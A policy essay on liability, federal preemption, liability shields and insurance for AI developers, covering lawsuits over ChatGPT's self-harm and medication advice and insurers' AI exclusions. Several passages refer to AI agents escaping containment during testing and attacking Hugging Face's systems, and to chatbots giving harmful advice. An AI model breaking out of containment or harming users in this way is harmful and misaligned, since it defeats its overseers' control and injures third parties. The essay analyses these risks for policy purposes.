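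Her parents' lawyers say the Model Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they write in the complaint, which IBTimes UK quotes.

The Raines had made a similar argument about self-harm in August 2025. They alleged that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its "disallowed content" two months before Adam died, and told the model to "take extra care" instead. TIME confirms an earlier change, from July 2022 guidelines that told ChatGPT to refuse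 such conversations to May 2024 guidelines that told it not to "change or quit the conversation".

OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. It called Wan's case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that she had used an older model, since withdrawn, and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. It also says that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical care", according to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*. OpenAI's replies give no reason why the rule for copyright should be firmer, though the company has yet to answer the Wan complaint in court. Wan's parents say OpenAI kept offering the older model, GPT-4o, after reporting in October 2025 that GPT-5 handled conversations about self-harm more safely.

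If the families are right, OpenAI set its firmest limits where identifiable copyright owners could demand a known sum for each violation, and weaker limits where nobody had yet won a case. That would mean targeted liability works. Benjamin Schenck, a lawyer for Wan's family, told a Seattle television station that they want to "create a cost" for companies that neglect consumer safety.

But the difference could have other causes. A filter can compare ChatGPT's reply with a known lyric, but dangerous medical advice may look just like good advice for a different patient. Refusing also does more harm in medicine. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and a chatbot that abruptly ends a conversation with a suicidal teenager could leave him more isolated. These are good reasons to avoid a blanket refusal, but not to help a patient secretly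 stop a prescribed drug. Lawsuits also aren't the only source of firm limits. OpenAI has its models refuse to help with biological weapons, and that limit didn't come from copyright owners.

Legislators could copy this method for catastrophic risk, but there would be too few violations for the damages to add up to much. Anthropic feared statutory damages because it had copied hundreds of thousands of books. Even at $150,000 each, the 80 or so losses of control that California alleges would cost OpenAI only about $12 million. To change how a developer contains its agents, the law would have to set damages by how dangerous each failure was, which would require the same risk estimates that make Weil's proposal so difficult.

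## Efforts to limit developers' liability by law

Apart from the copyright cases, most suits against AI developers rest on state law. A state legislature can change its own rules on negligence or product liability, and Congress can override the rules of all fifty states, because the Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law. Lawyers call this preemption. As of 4 December 2026, Congress hasn't used it to protect AI developers. But it has considered several proposals to override state AI laws, and a carelessly worded one could block tort claims too.

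### How a federal law can block a state claim

Preemption is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. It is implied when a court infers that federal law displaces a state law, usually because a company can't obey both or because the state law would frustrate the federal law's purpose. Occasionally a court decides that federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

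Tort claims are a difficult case because a verdict is not a regulation but can have the same effect. A company that has to pay for leaving out a safeguard will probably add it. To decide whether a federal statute blocks such claims, the Supreme Court has looked closely at the statute's wording. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), it let a widower sue over a boat engine that had no propeller guard, partly because the statute displaced only a state's "law or regulation". In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), it blocked a suit over a burst catheter because the statute displaced state "requirements", which the Court took to include tort duties.

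A federal statute may block tort claims even if it has a clause preserving them. The statute in Geier v. American Honda (2000) had such a clause, but the Supreme Court still rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and a verdict for the driver would have removed that choice.

### The federal attempts

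In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The House version targeted state laws and regulations on AI, so under the reasoning in Sprietsma, most tort suits would probably have survived it.

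President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to create the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI rules the administration considers "onerous" also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order does not bar tort suits, and the task force was not set up to contest those brought by bereaved families.

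Federal pressure has still weakened state legislation. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, the White House told the state senate's majority leader in a letter that a frontier-safety bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state that tried to enact Weil's strict liability might face similar opposition from the White House.

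On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency lacks the authority. Courts would decide the question for themselves, and without a federal AI statute, a state law has little to conflict with.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In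 a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The duty of care would help plaintiffs if they could sue under it, because they would no longer have to persuade each state's judges that a developer owed them one. But if only federal officials could enforce it and it replaced state duties, it would shield developers from plaintiffs' claims.

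### What the FRONTIER Act would do to tort claims

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public text. Section 9(b) would stop states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer could cite *Riegel* to argue that "requirement" includes tort duties.

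That argument would probably fail in most cases, because Section 9(c) exempts generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and negligence and product liability apply to everyone. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the clause as aimed at state frontier-safety statutes such as California's SB 53. The attorneys general could also keep their consumer-protection suits, though if the Act displaced SB 53, California could no longer treat a breach of it as an "unlawful" business practice.

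The duty to warn sought by the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs is less secure. If Judge Corley created a special rule requiring AI companies to report dangerous users to the police, OpenAI could call it a new obligation to report incidents. She could reduce that risk by basing the duty on ordinary negligence.

Implied preemption would be a bigger danger after a catastrophe. The Act would make the largest developers hire a federally licensed verifier to assess their safety work and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier approved a model that later helped someone release a pathogen, the developer could rely on Geier to argue that a jury should not reconsider a balance struck under federal law. The victims would answer that Congress had set only a minimum. Their case would be stronger if the bill expressly preserved tort claims, but it does not.

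The bill expressly limits suits against the verifiers. If a catastrophic risk materialises, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion when an AI agent wrecked its systems would have no claim against the verifier that approved the developer's containment. Few organisations would take on such work if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection is reasonable. But this protection leaves the risk of losing its licence as a verifier's main incentive to be careful, and the developer pays the verifier's fees.

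Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Her outline of 19 November would adopt "floor preemption", which overrides state laws weaker than the federal one but leaves stricter ones in place. She hasn't yet released the full text. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

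### California's SB 813

States can protect developers from liability directly, and California came close to doing so. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in March 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls this "near total immunity". It gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its cars' certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer.

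The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, considered itself one of the few bodies qualified to be a certifier.

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. He conceded much more than it might seem, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove a lack of care, and in a strict liability case the developer's care is usually irrelevant.

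Governor Newsom signed a very different law on 9 September 2026. It has the state certify auditors but does not require developers to hire one. In a suit over harm from AI, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An audit's findings can therefore help either side, so a developer that doubts its own safety work may prefer not to have one. The state has until January 2028 to set its criteria for auditors.

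Frontier developers did not visibly campaign for the shield. In April 2025, the committee listed only Fathom and 21 individuals as supporters, and California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), from January, listed the same ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not listed as supporters or opponents either time. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the original bill despite the immunity, complaining that its terms were vague and that it excluded industry from the certifying bodies.

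The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that by July, AI safety groups supported SB 813 and technology trade associations still opposed it. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed Illinois's SB 315, which makes audits compulsory and was a clearer test of their position than California's voluntary scheme.

Proposals to give certified developers protection from liability may return. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, expected similar bills in several other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

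### Is there a good case for a shield?

The usual argument for federal preemption is that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that some online-safety laws require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Most of that is tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

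This is a fair complaint about statutes, but a weaker reason to limit tort claims. Tort law also varies between states, and carmakers have coped with that for decades. Frontier developers are also not small companies. Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties would apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

Legal uncertainty is a better argument for a safe harbour. OpenAI doesn't know whether courts will treat ChatGPT as a product, or what precautions a jury will expect. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's work suggests that such unpredictability can discourage even careful companies. With a safe harbour, developers would know in advance what they must do. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favoured McNerney's original bill partly for its predictability.

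The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs' lawyers, replied that courts can already consider whether a company followed a recognised standard. If the standard is demanding, a developer that meets it has a good chance of winning a negligence case anyway. A shield therefore makes the most difference, they argued, when the standard is too weak, which is when victims most need to sue.

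A voluntary liability shield also gives developers little reason to guard against catastrophes. The hypothetical developer with the trillion-dollar risk expected to pay $100 million a year in damages, so it wouldn't buy the $400 million precaution just to be certified and freed from that liability. It might if certification also ended thousands of ordinary suits. Otherwise, the certifier would have to require a cheaper precaution, and certification would remove what little reason the developer had to do more.

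A legislature could avoid this by making the safety standard compulsory and offering limited protection to developers that meet it. This would be reasonable if inspectors could check compliance and the standard were updated as models changed. A liability cap alone would give the public nothing in return and would also weaken the case for insurance.

### The gun industry's shield

Congress has shielded an industry from lawsuits before. Starting in 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers, alleging that careless distribution and marketing had helped arm criminals. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 barred most suits against makers and dealers over crimes committed with their guns, including suits already pending.

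The 2005 law that shields gun makers from many lawsuits has exceptions, including for defective guns and for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook used the marketing exception and Connecticut's consumer-protection law to obtain a $73 million settlement in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the 2005 law barred Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Democrats have twice controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress since the law passed, but have not repealed it. In June 2026 six House Republicans introduced a bill to "clarify" its protections, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

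A similar law for AI would threaten the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University suits, because both concern a user's crimes. It would also protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, which would remove a financial reason to invest in safeguards against misuse. It would do less to stop suits over escaped agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running those agents and no outside criminal was involved.

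Congress can extinguish pending claims, but it generally can't reopen a final judgment. None of the families suing OpenAI has won a final judgment, so Congress could still extinguish their claims.

AI developers would find it harder to obtain a law limiting their liability than gun makers did, because millions of politically active gun owners supported the gun makers. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and the Senate's 99–1 vote suggests that few senators want to be seen protecting the industry from the states.

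### Proposals to enlarge liability

Some legislators want to make it easier to sue AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stronger protections.

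The AI LEAD Act would settle the dispute in the Raines' case over whether ChatGPT is a product. It would do less about catastrophes, because it doesn't make developers hold enough money or insurance to pay for one. Because it is a product liability law, it may also not cover a model that a company is only testing. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions against third parties would fit the Hugging Face breach better.

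California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars developers from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still raise other defences (CalMatters, *AB 316*). If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could argue that it hadn't been negligent, but not that the agents had caused the harm on their own.

Congress hasn't passed the AI LEAD Act, and Durbin retires in January. Democrats will be four Senate seats short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. A bill that broadly limits or expands liability therefore can't become law without support from both parties.

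## How insurers can make the insured safer

An insurer that agrees to pay a developer's damages has a reason to care how the developer tests and contains its models. The developer has less reason to care because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes a company safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect, and law professors have argued for years about how often that happens.

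### What an insurer has to know

The most direct tool is a premium that depends on the customer's risk. In a summary of their research published with the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue report that car insurers often give a 20% discount for a car fitted with LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover a stolen car. The owner can compare the discount with the price of the device. But to set the discount, the insurer must know how much the device reduces claims, which it usually learns from many earlier thefts.

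Inspections require expertise and access. Pollution insurers send engineers to check a landfill's construction and waste disposal. An inspector at a frontier developer would need to understand how agents escape and have access to the company's internal test records. Legal risk can also discourage insurers, because courts can hold them liable when they take on serious safety work for a customer, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, though he says he did this research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it.

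An insurer that can't price a precaution can still make it a condition of cover. It needs to know only that the precaution works and that the customer has adopted it. Insurers often save money by accepting the answers on an application and checking them closely only after a claim. If an answer is false, they can refuse to pay. That gives customers a reason to be honest, but after a catastrophe a refusal would leave the victims with only what the developer could pay.

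Deductibles require the least knowledge from the insurer. The customer pays the first part of any loss, so the insurer only has to set an amount that is large enough to matter to the customer but still affordable. A $10 million deductible might make a start-up careful, but it would hardly matter to OpenAI.

Exclusions work only if the insurer can define the loss in words that a court will accept. Before 2000, insurers excluded losses from the "millennium bug" and pressed customers to repair their software. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many insurers believed their business-interruption policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Even a well-drafted exclusion improves safety only if the customer responds by fixing the problem.

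Insurers can also pool their loss data, which helps small companies that have few claims of their own. The records must include which safeguards were in place when something went wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance records often omit this, partly because the lawyers whom insurers supply after a break-in sometimes don't want it written down.

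An insurer's last resort is to refuse cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. Refusal works well only if the insurer can recognise a bad customer before the losses arrive and the customer can't operate without cover. The second condition doesn't hold for frontier AI developers, who can train and release models without insurance.

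### Do insurers act as regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. Once a customer has paid its premium, every accident the insurer prevents saves it money. Competition also rewards an insurer that finds a cheap precaution, because it can charge less than its rivals. Government inspectors don't have this financial incentive, and courts see only the evidence the parties bring them.

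Their evidence includes insurers' crash tests for cars, lobbying for airbags and fire codes for buildings. They also cite workers' compensation, which requires employers to insure against staff injuries regardless of fault. They report some direct evidence that premiums based on each employer's record improved safety, especially in large firms. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that American injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers liable. Insurers' engineers probably contributed, but machinery and working conditions also changed a great deal in those years.

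Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers seldom do more than limit the damage that insurance creates. If a policy makes a firm 20% more careless and the insurer's inspections undo half of that, the public would still be safer without the policy. They also doubt that insurers gain much from safety research, because a rival can wait until an insurer has taught its customers to be careful and then offer them a lower price.

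In many cases, insurance has failed to make the insured safer. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and have encouraged box-ticking. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. He also cites Shauhin Talesh's finding that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued.

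The disagreement is partly about whether to compare insured companies with uninsured ones. Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples show that insurers can induce precautions, but Abraham and Schwarcz ask whether insurance leads to fewer accidents than no insurance would. Trout argues that the answer depends on how careful the customer was before it was insured. A judgment-proof company, which couldn't pay the damages it might owe, already takes too little care, so an insurer has more room to make it safer.

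Pollution studies suggest that insurance reduces the harm from large risks, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but either increases the harm from small, frequent spills or reduces it only weakly. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers, which cover a single industry and know it well, can be effective.

### Steam boilers

The classic success is a specialist insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Businessmen in Connecticut founded it in 1866, a year after boilers on the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The company sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers examined each boiler before the company would cover it, and regularly afterward.

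Boilers suited this method unusually well. An inspector could find a corroded plate or a stuck safety valve, and the same design stayed in service for years. Enough boilers were in use, and enough exploded, for engineers to learn what caused the explosions.

After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton in 1905, Massachusetts decided that private inspection wasn't enough and introduced compulsory boiler rules two years later. A national engineering code followed. Many states still accept inspections by insurers' engineers, so private inspection now works alongside compulsory rules. Boiler explosions eventually became rare, but better steel and compulsory rules also contributed, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from insurance.

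### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a closer precedent for catastrophic risk. In the 1950s, utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry the insurance that was available, then $60 million, and added $500 million of government money. It capped total liability at $560 million.

A promise by the operators to pay for one another's accidents has since replaced the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any loss above that.

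Insurers supply the first $500 million through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on this cover. Its nuclear engineers inspect the plants and adjust each premium according to what they find. Their ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, so the inspections seem to measure real risk.

The insurers were also good at estimating a risk with very little data. According to Trout, a 1981 study showed that their premiums implied serious core damage about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the government's estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

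American reactors have become much safer, and Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has inspectors and, unlike insurers, can shut a plant down. The operators' 1975 agreement to share the cost of accidents also did little by itself. They owed nothing until an accident happened, and according to Trout they set up no effective body to police themselves until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

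The pool also bears only about 3% of the $16 billion. Adjusted for inflation, its maximum cover is not much higher than it was in 1957. So insurers have shown that they can inspect a dangerous industry competently, but only while others carried most of the risk.

### Cyber insurance

Hacking resembles AI risk more than boilers or reactors do, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt. Cyber insurers have relied mainly on long questionnaires about a customer's defences. Schwarcz and Wolff say the questionnaires miss important details, such as how a company has configured its encryption. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improves its security often pays no less. Insurers could inspect more closely, but they fear losing customers to rivals that ask fewer questions.

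Insurers have had more success with requiring security controls. Trout reports that they now agree on demanding multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way, and software that detects intruders on individual machines. Some also scan customers' systems continuously instead of waiting for an annual form. Both are advances, though Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best.

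Cyber insurers have had good financial results. In 2017 they paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims and related costs, despite two enormous attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, when ransomware claims surged and some premiums doubled or tripled, and then it fell back. But insurers can keep the ratio low by charging enough and excluding enough losses from coverage, so a low ratio doesn't show that their customers suffered fewer break-ins.

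There is little evidence on whether insurers make their customers safer. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, calls cyber insurance a central motivator of better security but gives no measurements. Talesh and Bryan Cunningham studied insurers' new data tools in 2021 and concluded that the tools had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on what insurers do. CSIS observes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' claims about their security.

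Insurance may even encourage attacks. *The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, points out that ransoms paid by insurers finance more hacking, which increases the demand for insurance.

### What is different about frontier AI

The small number of frontier developers is partly an advantage, because an insurer can afford to send a team of experts to a company that buys a policy worth hundreds of millions of dollars. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. But an insurer with five customers can't average out its losses, and it can't easily afford to lose one by asking for too much.

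Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Trout thinks critics exaggerate this problem, because an insurer can test a model cheaply, whereas nobody can stress-test a working reactor to destruction. His argument is reasonable, but the Hugging Face breach began in this kind of test, so an insurer would want to know who was containing the agents.

Fast-changing models are harder to deal with. A policy usually lasts a year, and a developer may release several models in that time. An insurer that inspects the developer in January learns little about a model that finishes training in June. The insurer would need a right to inspect each new model before the developer releases it or uses it internally.

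The losses may also be correlated, meaning that one cause produces many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay close to $100 million every year. If all the businesses use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the average annual payout is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. It would have to hold enough capital to cover that year, or refuse to insure the businesses.

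### Compulsory cover, pools and audits

Trout's solution is to require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, and only for named catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each policy would be worth at least $2 billion. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would have little reason to challenge its owner.

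He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Members would have a direct interest in one another's safety, and could lend the mutual some engineers who understand the models. If developers failed to form one, the government could make insurers create a joint pool like the nuclear industry's, though premiums would probably be higher.

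A mutual would also need protection from antitrust law, because developers already face suits over alleged coordination. Trout says that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not if they organise a boycott. A mutual might therefore be sued for refusing to cover a reckless rival developer, which would weaken its most powerful tool.

CSIS proposes to fix the shortage of information first, with a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation. It also proposes that governments license independent organisations to check developers' safety work, and that Congress prepare a Price-Anderson-style backstop for losses too large for private insurers.

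AIUC already offers a private standard, AIUC-1, for companies that sell AI agents to other businesses. It sets requirements in areas such as security, reliability and misuse. Auditors check that a company meets them, testers try to make its agents misbehave, and the results help insurers decide whether to cover the company. The standard could help a bank choose a customer-service agent. It is less useful for catastrophic risk because, like product liability, it mainly concerns products that customers use, not a developer's internal tests.

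Several advocates of these schemes would profit from them. AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, argued for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which they wrote with Trout, and a mandate would create customers for their company. Dattani also sits on the board of METR, and Kvist is a former Anthropic employee. Auditors would gain work from any required standard, and insurers would gain from a backstop that left taxpayers with the largest losses. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason to prefer evidence from people who wouldn't profit.

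### Would it work for catastrophes?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one. If they couldn't, premiums would depend on something crude, such as revenue. Trout replies that even a crude premium would discourage excessive risk by making developers pay something in advance for future disasters. But he also says the leading developers could afford the premiums, and a charge that a company can easily afford and can't reduce by being careful won't change its behavior much.

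Insurers might also find it cheaper to reduce liability than to reduce harm. After a cyberattack, they sometimes supply lawyers who keep investigators' findings from the customer so that nobody can use the findings as evidence of negligence. The customer then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout accepts this criticism and wants strict liability and compulsory disclosure so that insurers have less to gain from hiding mistakes.

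Both that and the mandate would require legislation. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) that insurance probably won't work without liability. A broad liability shield would therefore undermine a mandate.

A more basic difficulty is that the policy covers only a small part of the possible loss. In the earlier example, a $400 million precaution would halve a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion expects to pay $2 million a year for this risk, so the precaution would save it only $1 million a year. Insurers charge much more than the expected loss when a risk is this uncertain, and Trout reports likely premiums of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for smaller policies. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Even if the insurer halved the premium in return for the precaution, the developer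 would save only $100 million, a quarter of the precaution's cost.

An insurer therefore has good reason to demand cheap precautions, such as sealing test environments and monitoring agents, but much less reason to demand that a developer hold back a valuable model. A mutual insurer would have the same limited exposure, and the developers that want to release the models would own it. Each developer might vote to restrain a rival, but would know that the others could do the same to its next model.

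## What insurers now offer and refuse AI developers

At the end of 2026, businesses that use AI, known as deployers, can buy insurance against some of what might go wrong, though usually for no more than $50 million. Most of this market is aimed at deployers, such as a builder who has a chatbot draft an estimate or a bank that gives an AI agent access to customers' accounts. Frontier developers can buy similar policies, but the coverage is tiny compared with what they could owe.

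### The three standard exclusions

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance. It pays when a business injures someone or damages property, and it covers certain other wrongs, such as defamation, under the name "personal and advertising injury". Many insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered them three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of each:

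| Form | Cover it changes | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

A family's claim over a suicide involves bodily injury, so CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 could exclude it, but CG 40 48 would not. CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 would both exclude a defamation claim over a chatbot's false statement. CG 35 08 would not, but the type of cover it changes doesn't pay for defamation anyway.

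The words "arise out of" can give CG 40 47 a broad reach. If a contractor uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job, an insurer could invoke the clause against a later claim on that job, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Almost every claim about a frontier developer's products arises out of generative AI, so with CG 40 47 attached, OpenAI's policy might cover little more than accidents on its premises, such as a visitor slipping in the lobby.

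A court might not enforce a broad AI exclusion. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, which takes the policyholders' side, notes that judges interpret exclusions narrowly and often refuse to let one "swallow" the cover a customer paid for. It suggests this argument may be particularly strong for technology companies. Older policies may also help developers, because general liability cover usually depends on when the injury happened. Adam Raine, for example, died in April 2025, before any of these exclusion forms existed.

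The exclusions would have made little difference to the Hugging Face breach, since general liability policies don't usually treat data as property. Cyber policies suit a break-in better, but they typically exclude bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, which relays a CNBC report. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, the cyber insurer could refuse to pay for the deaths, and so could a general liability insurer using CG 40 47.

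Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for policies that protect directors and officers or cover professional mistakes. It excludes claims over any "use, deployment, or development" of AI and over a company's statements about AI, which would leave a frontier developer's directors with almost no coverage.

### How many insurers use them

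Insurers generally have to file new wording with state regulators before they can use it. A review by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. They came from every state except Minnesota, and 2,369 were already in force, Rosanes reports. "In force" means that an insurer may add the exclusion to policies in that state, not that any customer has lost cover. One insurer filing the same form in 40 states would account for 40 records.

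Estimates of how often regulators approve the exclusions vary widely. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, says regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, puts approvals at just over 41% and rejections below 1%. The 41% figure covers a broader set of filings from the first months of 2026, many of which regulators had probably not yet decided. By either estimate, regulators rarely stop insurers from adding the exclusions. When they object, it is usually because the wording is too broad or doesn't define generative AI.

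Approval of an exclusion form doesn't show that insurers use it. Big "I" describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer may apply only to its riskiest customers or never use. AIG told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. AIG and Chubb can now use the Verisk forms, but that is not evidence that they do. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described a "limited rollout".

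Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes it.

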